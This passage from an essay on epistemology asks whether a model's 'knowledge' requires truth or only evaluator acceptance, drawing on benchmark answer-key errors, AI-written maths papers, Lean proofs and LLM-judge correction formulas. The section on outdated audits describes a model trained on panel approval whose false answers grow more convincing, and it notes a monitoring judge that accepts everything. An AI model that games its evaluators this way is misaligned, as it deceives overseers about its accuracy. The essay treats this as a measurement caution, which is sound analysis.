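These descriptions mostly treat the old keys as having been wrong all along. Epoch keeps the old version of FrontierMath online, but it announced that it had found errors in 42% of the problems. If the new version were like a change to football's offside rule, the old answers would still count as correct, as goals scored under the old rule do.

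This is evidence about how auditors think, but it doesn't prove that knowledge requires truth. People can successfully rely on a false assumption. Navigators found their way for centuries by treating the stars as lights on a sphere that turns around the Earth. A defender of the acceptance reading can answer, as she did about the hurried readers, that the auditors are a better-informed group of evaluators.

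The audits disagree, which is a difficulty for her. FutureHouse put the share of wrong answer keys at 29%, and the organisers put it at 18%. If each figure only recorded what one group rejected, both could be right and the groups would have nothing to dispute. But the organisers objected that FutureHouse's method was close to letting a single dissenting expert flag a question, and that this flags too many good ones. That objection makes sense only if some of the flagged keys are correct whatever the dissenting expert thinks.

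### Seven hundred manuscripts

A wrong answer key can lead evaluators to reject a true answer. A true answer can also go unaccepted because nobody has checked it yet, and in mathematics checking may take years.

Checking a proof is easier in a competition than for an unsolved problem, where nobody has a model solution to mark against. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Scientific American describes it, school students write proofs, often several pages long, for six problems worth seven points each. The markers know that every problem has a solution. Even so, a company that announces a perfect score for its AI is reporting that somebody accepted proofs worth 42 points, and it matters whether the markers were the Olympiad's own or chosen by the company.

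On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, most of them produced largely by an unreleased model. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, in 372 groups. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about which tasks are hard for computers. An independent panel of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but didn't endorse the findings.

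According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, a day after releasing them, because a sign error ruined the argument in one and affected the two related papers. It also revised 14 others, some for faults in the proofs or in the statements of the results.

Much of the rest was still waiting for review in late November. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a proof that a computer can check. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and admits that results without such a proof may contain mistakes. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly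 serious ones.

If a model writes a sound proof that no mathematician has read, then on the truth-entailing reading it may already know the theorem, provided it meets the other conditions, even though nobody is yet entitled to say so with confidence. On the acceptance reading, with mathematicians as the evaluators, the model doesn't know the theorem yet and may never know it. One mathematician, writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), reports that a colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. If every editor rejected a sound proof because it was badly written, the model would never know the theorem on the acceptance reading.

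The same mathematician asked one of OpenAI's public models, GPT-5.6 Sol, about the release, and it dismissed at least one of the best-known results as a hallucination. Anyone who counts models as evaluators must then decide how much weight to give GPT-5.6 Sol's judgment. On the truth-entailing reading, its reply is at most weak evidence that the result is false.

The withdrawn manuscripts are less straightforward because a theorem can be true even if its proof has a wrong sign. But the error left the model without good grounds for the theorem, so on the truth-entailing reading the model didn't know it on 6 October. If OpenAI was the evaluator group and accepted what it published, then on the acceptance reading the model knew the theorem on Tuesday and no longer knew it by Wednesday night.

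### What a proof checker settles

The checkable proofs are in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can verify every step. A writer who can't yet prove a step can put "sorry" in its place. OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs in August 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that their "sorry" count was zero, meaning no step was missing.

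If the checker works properly, a formal statement whose proof it accepts does follow from the axioms that the proof uses. People still have to decide whether the formal statement expresses what mathematicians meant. Someone trying to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two prime numbers, might write "odd" instead of "prime" by mistake. The checker will then accept a one-line proof, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. The checker is working correctly and the statement it accepted is true, but it would be a mistake to announce that Goldbach's conjecture was proved.

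Comparing statements takes much less work than reading proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that OpenAI's August release listed its twelve main formal statements and the axioms behind them, so a reader checking the translation had to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The release gave its review status as "agent-reviewed", and review by other mathematicians hadn't begun.

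A Lean proof can also differ from the paper that comes with it. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. It came with a Lean proof, but a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that this proof doesn't match the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean version contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If Hansen is right, the model may well know the result. But the checker approved only the Lean proof, so mathematicians still have to read the paper's argument for themselves.

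A proof checker has an extremely low false-acceptance rate for formal statements, so when it accepts a proof, the two readings almost always lead to the same conclusion about whether the model knows the formal statement. They can still differ when the formal statement doesn't capture the intended meaning, or when a result has no formal proof and so may be true without the checker having accepted it. Even for formal statements, truth isn't the same as the checker's approval. If somebody found a bug that let Lean accept a proof of 0 = 1, mathematicians would repair Lean, as Epoch repaired its grader, rather than conclude that the statement had been true before the repair.

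OpenAI vouched more fully for its August results than for its October ones. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which announced the August results, the company says that its system produced the arguments but that it takes responsibility for their correctness. In Brandom's terms, it undertook the model's claims as its own. In October it published hundreds of results and warned that some might be wrong, which is closer to passing on somebody else's claims. A reader of the October release who says that the model knows all 372 groups of results is vouching for more than OpenAI did.

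### Open to whom?

An earlier episode shows how easily people mistake a statement about what someone accepts for a statement about mathematics. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists Erdős's problems and marks some of them "open". According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom explained that "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed.

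Bloom calls a problem "open" when he doesn't know of a solution. There was nothing wrong with that on his own site, but other people took the word to mean that nobody had solved the problem. Researchers who define "the model knows p" as three doctors accepting p run the same risk, because readers may take it to mean that p is true.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI said that its model had solved another of mathematics' major prize problems by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. It didn't publish the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with it, and according to Hindustan Times the members want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it.

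On the acceptance reading, with the committee as evaluator, the model doesn't yet know that the theory has this foundation, but it will once the five physicists are convinced. On the truth-entailing reading, convincing the committee won't change what the model knows. The model may have known the result since October if the proof is sound, and it will never know the result if the result is false. The physicists seem to see their task in line with this second reading, since they are asking whether the proof is correct.

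## Stating, checking and disputing a claim under each reading

If the proof convinces the five physicists, they could announce that the model knows Yang–Mills theory has a sound foundation, or only that they have accepted the model's proof. The two announcements need different details and checks, and an objection to one may not apply to the other.

### One finding, written both ways

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes Li and a few colleagues asking each new language model what it knows about USTC Hackergame, a yearly computer-security contest at a Chinese university. The contest's challenges have unusual Chinese titles. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o "knew the contest existed" but "invented" the titles. Nine months later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real titles from the 2023 contest, which anyone can compare with the solutions in the official archive.

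Li's verbs follow the truth-entailing reading, since the contest does exist and GPT-4o's titles were fake. On that reading, the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet might go like this:

> In February 2025, when asked "What do you know about USTC Hackergame?", Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed that it knew these nineteen titles from the 2023 contest.

On the acceptance reading, it would be:

> In February 2025, Li's group compared the titles that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave with the official archive, and accepted these nineteen.

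The first version has to state p, here the list of titles, and the conditions under which the model gives it. These include the wording and language of the question, the number of attempts, and whether the model could search the web. Conditions matter even more when the claim is that a model doesn't know something. Li warns that safety training makes some models refuse questions they could have answered, which can lower their scores by tens of percentage points.

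The second version needs all this and also the group, the procedure and the date of the decision. The procedure can greatly change the result. In Li's test, some questions ask for a computer scientist's field of research. The judge, another language model, accepts an answer only if it names the right field and a checkable detail, such as a paper or a co-author. A judge that required only the field would accept many more lucky guesses.

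The date in the first version is when the model knew the titles, and the date in the second is when people accepted them. If the archive had a misprint in one title and the model had repeated it, the first version would be false and the second would still be true. Shortening the second version to "Claude knows nineteen titles" drops the group, the procedure and the date, and readers will take the shortened version for the first.

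### From the share accepted to the share true

Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions and a panel accepts or rejects each answer. Anyone can check how many answers the panel accepted by counting. To find out how many are true, one also has to know how often the panel makes each kind of mistake. Let

- A be the share of all answers that the panel accepts,
- a be the share of all answers that are true,
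- s be the share of true answers that the panel accepts, and
- f be the panel's false-acceptance rate.

True answers that the panel accepts make up a·s of the total. False answers make up 1 − a of the total, and the panel accepts a share f of those. Adding the two gives

A = a·s + (1 − a)·f.

The right-hand side equals f + a·(s − f), so if s is greater than f,

a = (A − f) ÷ (s − f).

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published it as a way of estimating how many people have a disease from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it in the same way. Researchers now apply it to language models that grade other models, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the form above. (Many papers use the test's specificity, which is 1 − f, so their formula looks different.)

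If 700 of the 1,000 answers are true and the panel accepts 95% of them, it accepts 665 true answers. The table shows the results for three false-acceptance rates.

| False-acceptance rate f | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | All answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.10** | 665 | 30 | 695 | 95.7% |
| **0.40** | 665 | 120 | 785 | 84.7% |
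| **0.60** | 665 | 180 | 845 | 78.7% |

The model's accuracy is 70% in every row, and the formula recovers it each time. In the middle row, for example, (0.785 − 0.40) ÷ (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.70. On the acceptance reading, the model knows 150 more answers with the most lenient panel than with the strictest, although it gave both panels the same answers. On the truth-entailing reading, it knows at most 700 of its answers, and fewer if some were lucky guesses.

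The strictest panel accepts fewer answers than are true, because it rejects 35 true answers and accepts only 30 false ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the share of answers accepted overstates accuracy when a is below f ÷ (f + 1 − s) and understates it when a is above, where a is accuracy, s is the share of true answers accepted, and f is the share of false answers accepted. With s at 0.95, the dividing line is 67% accuracy if f is 0.10 and 89% if f is 0.40.

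Comparing two models' acceptance rates can understate the difference in their accuracy. If the panel accepts correct answers at rate s and wrong answers at rate f for both models, the difference between their acceptance rates is the difference between their accuracies multiplied by s − f. With s at 0.95 and f at 0.40, a model that is right 70% of the time has an acceptance rate of 78.5%, and one that is right 40% of the time has a rate of 62%, so a 30-point difference in accuracy becomes a 16.5-point difference in acceptance.

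### Auditing a sample

In practice, s and f have to be estimated, usually by having people check a random sample of the answers more carefully than the panel did. Suppose they check 200 answers and find 140 true and 60 false. If the panel had accepted 133 of the true answers and 24 of the false ones, the estimates would be 133/140, or 0.95, for s and 24/60, or 0.40, for f.

These are small numbers, and chance affects them. Had the panel happened to accept 18 of the 60 false answers, the formula would have put the model's accuracy at 75%, and with 30 it would have said 63%. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the estimate as approximately

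[A(1 − A)/n + (1 − a)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + a²·s(1 − s)/m₁] ÷ (s − f)²,

where n is the number of answers the panel judged, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of false and true answers in the audit. For the middle row of the table, this gives a 95% margin of about 9 points either way, so the report should say that the model's accuracy is between 61% and 79%. (Lee and colleagues also make some small adjustments for small samples.) With f at 0.10 the margin would be about 5 points, and with f at 0.60 about 14.

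A margin calculated from the panel's 785 acceptances alone would be only 2.5 points. The estimate would look far more precise, but its range would exclude the correct figure of 70%.

A judge has to be fairly accurate before its verdicts add much to an audit by people. In the audit of 200 answers, people found 140 true, which gives an estimate of 70% with a margin of 6 points. That is more precise than the corrected estimate for the middle panel and slightly less precise than the one for the strictest. Lee and colleagues tested seven language models as judges of conversations from Chatbot Arena, and the correction did not beat using the human labels alone for any of them. It did beat them on an easier benchmark, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

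*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows the correction in use. A judge model decided which of 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. In a labelled sample, it identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3 of 94 other pairs as similar, so s was 0.87 and f was 0.03. To allow for chance, the researchers recalculated the result 10,000 times with randomly redrawn papers and error rates. The labelled sample had no pairs from two human reviewers, so they had to assume that the judge made mistakes at the same rate on those pairs, an assumption they call "plausible but untested".

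### When the correction goes wrong

If s equals f, the panel accepts true and false answers at the same rate, so its verdicts give no information about which answers are true, and the formula divides by zero. Its results also become erratic when s is only slightly larger than f, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out.

This can happen even when the reported results look good. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions and reported a failure rate of 0%. Such a judge accepts everything, so s and f could both be 1, which would make the formula zero divided by zero. The paper concludes that someone who sees only the 0% can't put any limit on the true failure rate without independent data from humans. The smallest judge in Wang's experiment was close to accepting everything by the end of training.

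An out-of-date audit is harder to notice. Suppose that developers audit the panel once, find that f is 0.40, and then train the model to win the panel's approval. The model's accuracy stays at 70%, but its false answers become more convincing and f rises to 0.60. The panel now accepts 845 answers. If the developers still use 0.40, they will calculate from the formula that accuracy has risen to 81%. The false-acceptance rates that Wen and colleagues measured rose by about this much, so a developer who trains on a panel's approval should repeat the audit afterwards.

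The formula stays accurate when the model is right more or less often, as long as s and f stay the same. If the next model gets only 400 answers right, the middle panel will accept 380 true and 240 false ones, 620 in all, and the formula correctly gives 40%. But a developer who assumed that 84.7% of the 620 were true, because that was the share last time, would count 525 true answers instead of 380.

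The rate also depends on how hard the cases are, for people as well as for models. *From Alarms to Probabilities* applies the formula to people who reviewed recordings of industrial machinery for faults. In a blind test on the hardest cases, their false-positive rate was 58%. For recordings with clear signs, the paper puts the rate at 5–10%. The paper therefore corrects each group of recordings separately. Anyone who audits a panel on easy questions and applies the result to hard ones will underestimate f.

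A defender of the acceptance reading can use all this arithmetic. Lee and colleagues define "true accuracy" as what humans judge correct, and assume that the humans agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. She can therefore say that the formula uses the panel's acceptance rate to predict the auditors' acceptance rate. She and her opponents disagree only if the auditors later discover that they mislabelled some answers, just as they disagree over a faulty answer key.

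### When two groups disagree about one answer

The formula estimates how many answers are true but not which ones, so people who dispute a single answer have to look at that answer.

Li found that Wikidata credited the screenplay of the film *Lady Snowblood* to Kazuo Kamimura, who illustrated the manga it was based on. The actual screenwriter was Norio Osada. Suppose a model answers "Norio Osada", graders who rely on Wikidata reject the answer, and two film historians accept it.

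| | Truth-entailing reading | Acceptance reading |
|---|---|---|
| **What do they disagree about?** | Who wrote the screenplay, or whether the model had good enough grounds for its answer | Nothing, if each group reports its own decision. If both claim to speak for film experts in general, what those experts accept |
| **What would settle it?** | The film's credits and the production records, and for the model's grounds, further questions to the model | A record of the decision, or a survey of the experts |
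| **Who has to show what?** | Those who say that the model knows must show that Osada wrote it and that the model wasn't guessing | Those who report a decision must show that the group made it, how and when |
| **What if the credits name Osada?** | The graders retract their claim that his name was wrong | The graders' rejection stays on record with its date, and they add a new entry if they change their minds |

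On the truth-entailing reading, the graders also need to explain why they deny that the model knows. "The model doesn't know that Osada wrote it" might mean that he didn't write it, or that he did but the model guessed. The historians need to know which, because they can use the credits to answer only the first objection.

The burden of proof in the table follows MacFarlane's rule that people must defend or withdraw what they assert. He also lets a speaker pass a challenge on to whoever she relied on for the claim. A journalist who writes that the model knows who wrote *Lady Snowblood* can therefore refer doubters to the historians. If the historians can't answer them, she has to withdraw the claim.

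MacFarlane adds that someone can withdraw a claim without admitting that it was irresponsible to make it. He is thinking of cases in which standards have risen, but the same seems true of graders who trusted a database that is usually right. He also says that if someone keeps failing to defend or withdraw her claims, people may stop treating her remarks as assertions and treat them like readings from an instrument. It is sensible to treat an automatic grader's output this way, because the grader can't respond to a challenge. The people who publish that output as a claim about what a model knows should be ready to defend the claim.

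### Retraction or a new dated entry

When an answer key changes, a claim that a model knew the old answer needs to be retracted only if that answer was wrong when the claim was made. Li found that Wikidata still gave Los Gatos as the headquarters of the electronics company Roku, which had moved to San Jose in 2019. About three-quarters of Li's questions about headquarters were out of date in this way. A model that answered "Los Gatos" in 2018 was right, so someone who said then that it knew where Roku was based only needs to add a new entry for the years after the move. Kamimura was never the screenwriter, so a claim that some model knew he was must have been false from the start.

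Wikidata editors can mark this difference by ranking a statement as preferred, normal or deprecated. According to an archived Wikidata help page, the statement naming a city's current mayor gets the preferred rank, and "deprecated" is reserved for statements that contain errors or were never correct. Under this rule, editors should keep Los Gatos as a former headquarters and deprecate Kamimura's screenwriting credit.

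Editors don't always follow the rule. In a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, where developers track problems with the site, one contributor complained that people deprecate once-correct population figures because they are old, and another replied that this was "definitely wrong". Someone also suggested adding a rank called "outdated", because "normal" covers both old but valid values and alternative views.

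Wikimedia Deutschland had described the ranks differently before introducing them. Preferred statements were to be the most current and most widely accepted, while deprecated statements might be widespread but "actually not accepted anymore". Unlike the later rule, this description would let editors deprecate a true statement merely because it was no longer accepted, so it is closer to the acceptance reading.

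On the acceptance reading, an entry can still be retracted if it misrecords the evaluators' decision, for example because the secretary ticked the wrong box. If the evaluators change their minds, they add a new entry and keep the old one. This preserves an accurate history of their decisions, but a reader who finds only the old entry has no warning that the answer was wrong.

A retraction can also affect other conclusions. Li had sorted questions by difficulty based partly on which models got them right. Correcting an answer therefore meant reassessing the question's difficulty, because the models had been graded against the wrong answer.

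### Questions without a neutral answer key

A fact could settle each dispute discussed so far. But the parties may not agree on what would settle some questions, such as which country owns a disputed territory.

Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, collected 251 disputed territories from Wikipedia and asked language models, in English and in the claimants' languages, which claimant each territory belonged to. The researchers couldn't name exactly one controlling country for 90 of the territories. They say the subject has "no ground-truth", so they measured how often answers agreed with a database or with each other and called the result a "concurrence score" instead of accuracy.

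When they asked GPT-4 in Russian whether Crimea was a territory of Russia or Ukraine, it said Russia, and mentioned that other countries recognise it as Ukraine's. In Ukrainian it said Ukraine, and mentioned that the annexation was illegal. With instructions to answer as a UN peacekeeper, it said Ukraine in both languages. (GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may answer differently.)

Territorial disputes are the best case for the acceptance form. A researcher who writes that GPT-4 knows Crimea is Ukrainian endorses Ukraine's claim. She may be right to do so. But if she only wants to describe the model, she can report which answer it gave in which language and which governments accept that answer, and both sides could agree with her report.

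Li and colleagues don't always keep to this form. They call models with lower scores "less knowledgeable", although the scores measure agreement with a table from Wikipedia. On a subject without a ground truth, it would have been safer to say that these models' answers matched the table less often.

Many contested questions contain several questions with ordinary answers, so the acceptance form is less necessary than it first seems. "Is Crimea a territory of Russia or Ukraine?" could mean who controls Crimea, whom most other countries recognise as its owner, or who ought to have it. Russia has controlled it since 2014, and most countries regard it as part of Ukraine. A model can know both facts on the truth-entailing reading, and supporters of either side can check them.

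Sometimes stating a convention is enough to give a claim a clear truth value. *MetacouplingLLM* (2026) describes a database of which countries and regions border one another. The World Bank's standard maps leave out 24 disputed areas, and users can either keep these gaps or assign each area to the country that administers most of it. They can also choose whether borders that consist only of inland water count as land borders. The database has 326 pairs of countries with a land border if all such water borders count, 321 if only those with a fixed crossing count, and 307 if none do. "There are 326 pairs" has no clear truth value until somebody says which rule applies. Once the rule is part of p, p is true or false regardless of who accepts it.

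Many questions seem contested but are not. In Bojie Li's audit, the largest group of faulty questions were ambiguous ones, such as a question about "South Island", which could be in New Zealand or in Lake Turkana in Kenya. Naming the country removes the ambiguity. Governments can also disagree about a question that has a factual answer. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models on four disputes in East Asia. Two are about who owns certain islands, but another is about Japan's sexual slavery of Korean women during the Second World War. Documents and testimony can establish what happened to those women, regardless of what any government accepts.

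People who agree on who controls a place and who recognises whom can still disagree about who owns it. Ownership may depend partly on acceptance, but by states rather than graders. *Ontological Foundations of State Sovereignty* (2025) treats sovereignty as an interplay of law, recognition by other countries and political reality. A panel of graders can't make an island Vietnamese by marking "Vietnam" correct. Even if ownership depends partly on recognition, the graders can be wrong about how much recognition a country has.

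Wikidata listed Loaita Cay, an islet in the South China Sea, under Vietnam, although China and the Philippines also claim it. Bojie Li's audit dropped the question about which country the islet belongs to. Its other remedy for contested places was to keep Wikidata's answer and warn that the judge accepts whatever Wikidata documents. Dropping the question is better if the score is meant to measure how much a model knows. If the score is only meant to measure how often a model agrees with Wikidata, the question can stay, but the warning should appear next to the score.

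### A form with separate lines for acceptance and truth

Wikidata already partly separates the two facts. According to its help page, every statement needs a source that makes the claim, "whether or not the claim is true". *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata cultural heritage records* describes several ways editors can record a claim without fully asserting it, for example because it is somebody's opinion or holds only for a certain time or place.

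A report on a language model can do the same by putting the evaluators' decision on one line and the truth of the answer on another. The dates and procedures below are invented, and the last column uses the middle panel from the calculation above.

| | The screenplay | The disputed islet | The test of 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer and conditions** | "Norio Osada", in English, on the first attempt, without web search | "Vietnam", in English, on the first attempt, without web search | One answer to each question, in English, without web search |
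| **Evaluators' decision** | 3 March: graders using Wikidata rejected it. 10 March: two historians using the film's credits accepted it | 3 March: graders using Wikidata accepted it | 3 March: a panel of three accepted 785 by majority vote |
| **Is it true?** | Yes | Unsettled, since China, Vietnam and the Philippines all claim the islet | About 70% of the answers are (95% interval: 61–79%) |
| **Evidence for that verdict** | The film's credits | The three governments' claims | An audit of 200 answers, in which the panel accepted 133 of 140 true ones and 24 of 60 false ones |
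| **Later changes** | 11 March: the graders retracted their verdict, because Wikidata had the wrong name | None | None. The developers must repeat the audit if they train the model on the panel's approval |

If the graders retract their decision of 3 March, it stays on the form, because they did make it. The line about truth may also change, but only when somebody finds better evidence about the film, the islet or the 1,000 answers. A writer who wants to say that the model knows Osada wrote the screenplay can rely on the form for the truth of the answer, but still has to find out whether the model was guessing. For Loaita Cay, she can say that graders using Wikidata accepted "Vietnam" on 3 March.

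## What is left of knowledge without the truth condition

If people kept only the line of the form that records the evaluators' decision, and said "the model knows that p" whenever the decision was to accept, how many of its usual purposes could the word "know" still serve?

A railway asks three clerks to check a language model's answers to passengers. One answer is that the last train to the coast leaves at 10.40 pm. The clerks rely on memory and accept this answer, but the train leaves at 10.15.

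### Telling someone else

A passenger who hears that the model knows the last train leaves at 10.40 will plan her evening around that time, because she thinks she has learned when the train leaves. People ordinarily use "know" this way. In one of Bricker's examples, someone tells a lunch thief that the whole office knows what he has been doing, which would make no sense if the thefts were only a story the office accepted.

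On the acceptance reading, the passenger has learned only what three clerks accepted. To conclude anything about the train, she also needs the premise that what the clerks accept about trains is usually true. She may have good reason to believe that, but "know" no longer implies that the answer is true. Whoever passes the answer on isn't vouching for it either, whereas Brandom thinks someone who ascribes knowledge does vouch for what is said to be known.

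The change would also affect who may assert what. Timothy Williamson argues that a person should assert p only if she knows p, and Lossau takes him to mean that knowing p gives her the right to assert it. If the clerks' acceptance determines who knows what, the model has the right to announce that the last train leaves at 10.40, but a cleaner who watches it leave at 10.15 every night has no right to say so until the clerks agree with her. Bricker makes a similar point about the sociologists' version, which would probably exclude much of what people ordinarily know by looking.

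### The road to Larissa

In W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation of Plato's *Meno*, Socrates describes a man who has a correct opinion about the road to Larissa but has never travelled it. Socrates says this man would guide others there just as well as someone who knew the way. Meno then wonders why anyone prizes knowledge above correct opinion.

In Plato's *Meno*, a guide with only a true belief about the road to Larissa leads travellers there as well as a guide who knows the road. This is a puzzle for anyone who thinks that knowledge is more than true belief. It is a worse one for the acceptance reading, which doesn't require truth, the only thing the two guides have in common. A guide who is wrong about the road won't reach Larissa, even if the whole town has approved his route.

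Socrates answers Meno by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which in legend walked away unless someone tied them down. True opinions are valuable while they stay, he says, but they escape unless reasoning about causes ties them down. Williamson gives a modern version of this answer. A burglar spends all night searching a house, although the risk of getting caught grows by the hour. Williamson thinks "he knew there was a diamond in the house" explains his persistence better than "he truly believed there was". A true belief could have come from a false tip that the diamond was under the bed, when it was in a drawer, and the burglar would then have gone home after finding nothing under the bed.

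McGlynn (2008) quotes Williamson's general method for answering proposed substitutes for "knows". If a substitute isn't necessary and sufficient for knowing, one can construct a case in which the difference has effects. Such a case is easy to construct for acceptance. Suppose the burglar's gang all accept that there is a diamond, but there isn't one. Their acceptance may explain why he searches all night, but it can't explain his coming home with a diamond, since there is none to find.

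Acceptance can therefore do part of the job. Other people's agreement often keeps someone at a task by tying an opinion down, but it does this for false opinions as well as true ones. Bricker points out that truth doesn't always affect behaviour either. If someone removes the diamond at midnight and the burglar doesn't notice, the burglar stops knowing that it is there but goes on searching exactly as before. This is a good objection to using knowledge to explain how long he searches, but not to using it to explain his success, because whether he finds the diamond depends on whether it is still in the house.

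In *Knowledge, Action, and Defeasibility*, Pavese connects knowledge with intentional action. She argues that someone can intentionally sabotage a rival by drugging his drink only if they know the drug will harm his performance. If a panel's acceptance settled what the saboteur knew, whether the sabotage was intentional could depend on how the panel had voted about the drug.

### Seeming to know, and when to stop asking

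The acceptance reading can sometimes distinguish knowing from seeming to know. A passenger may find the model's answer convincing and then learn that the clerks rejected it. On this reading, the model seemed to her to know but didn't. The clerks can't draw the same distinction for themselves, because if an answer convinces all three, they accept it, and then the model knows. Bricker notes that we normally use "knows" to describe how the world is and "believes" to describe how somebody takes it to be. If knowledge is whatever a group endorses, both words describe what people think, and he doubts that the remaining difference would interest epistemologists much.

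Acceptance is better than truth at ending an inquiry. The clerks have to print a notice by noon, and once they accept an answer, they can print it and turn to the next question. Plenty of committees work this way and would get little done otherwise.

A person who has found out when a train leaves doesn't need to ask again. Clerks who have only voted to accept a model's answer of 10.40 may still have reason to call the driver. On the acceptance reading, however, the model already knows the departure time, and the call could only end that knowledge by leading the clerks to withdraw their acceptance. This reading also implies that the clerks could complete any inquiry by accepting the model's first answer, whatever it was.

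### Accepted answers that contradict each other

People also use what they know as premises. Let p be "the last train leaves at 10.40" and q be "the last train stops at the harbour". The clerks decide by majority.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First clerk** | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| **Second clerk** | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| **Third clerk** | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
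| **Majority** | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

Each clerk is consistent, but the group isn't. It accepts p and accepts q, yet by two votes to one it holds that they aren't both true. If the model gives all three answers, on the acceptance reading it knows all three, although they can't all be true. A passenger who reasons from the first two answers will expect to reach the harbour on the 10.40, but the clerks will tell her that there is no such train.

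Christian List and Philip Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. Suppose that a group has to judge p, q, "p and q" and the negations of these. List and Pettit showed that no voting rule can do all of the following:

- handle any combination of consistent and complete views that the members might hold;
- count every member equally;
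- decide each proposition in the same way, using only the members' views on that proposition; and
- always give the group complete and consistent judgements that include whatever follows from them.

The clerks can avoid inconsistency by giving up one of these. They could vote only on p and q and accept whatever follows, but then they would accept "p and q", which two of the three reject. They could require unanimity, which keeps their accepted answers consistent as long as each clerk is consistent. In this example, though, they would accept neither p nor q nor the negation of either, so the passenger would get no answer.

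Truths can't conflict in this way, since whatever follows from truths is true. This holds whether or not a person always knows what follows from the things she knows. Closure is the principle that she does, at least when she knows that it follows. Most philosophers accept some version of it, but Turri found in five studies that people are ambivalent about it in ordinary practice, particularly when somebody has worked the conclusion out rather than seen it. If he is right, failing closure is not a serious problem by itself. The clerks' problem is more serious because their accepted answers contradict one another.

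### "We were wrong"

On Wednesday the clerks see the printed timetable and say, "We were wrong on Monday about the last train." They did accept 10.40 on Monday, and they may have followed their procedure perfectly, so the standard by which they were wrong can't be their own acceptance at the time. If they had no other standard, they could say that they had changed their minds but not that they had made a mistake.

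This argument shows that the clerks need truth, or something like it, to judge answers, but not that truth has to be part of what "know" means. They could say, "The model knew on Monday that the train left at 10.40, and it was wrong." But that sounds like a contradiction or, as with Hazlett's ulcer sentence, a figure of speech. A more ambitious reply replaces truth with acceptance by somebody else.

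The simplest substitute for truth is the group's own later acceptance. On this view, Monday's answer was wrong because the clerks rejected it on Wednesday. But if the timetable burns on Thursday, and by Friday the clerks have forgotten the correction and gone back to 10.40, the view implies that Wednesday's correction was the mistake and that the clerks fixed it by forgetting. Counting only later groups with better evidence would, through the word "better", bring truth back in, as it did when unhurried readers corrected hurried ones.

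In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Charles Sanders Peirce explained truth as the opinion on which everyone who investigates is fated to agree in the end. On this view, the loss of a burnt timetable does not matter if investigators can eventually make up for it. But some facts leave no trace, as when the diamond thief destroys all the evidence. Peirce saw this problem and answered that it is unphilosophical to suppose that a clear question would remain unanswered if investigation were carried far enough. Yet if nobody noted the minute at which a train left one night in 1891, it is hard to see how any amount of research could recover it, even though the train did leave at a particular minute.

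In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), Crispin Wright calls a statement superassertible if some warrant for it would survive any amount of scrutiny and any improvement in our information. This definition doesn't require an end of inquiry. The train of 1891 is still a problem, because there may be no such warrant for any statement about the exact minute it departed. Wright doesn't offer superassertibility as an account of truth for every subject. It suits subjects where it is odd to suppose that something could be true beyond all possible evidence, such as what is funny, but not departure times.

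Peirce's and Wright's proposals raise a further problem for the acceptance reading, because the clerks' votes would no longer decide whether the model knows. The model would know that the train leaves at 10.40 only if investigators would eventually agree that it does, or if some warrant for the claim would survive further scrutiny. Three votes on a Monday guarantee neither. Knowledge would again have a truth condition, together with a theory of what truth is.

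### Is nearly true enough?

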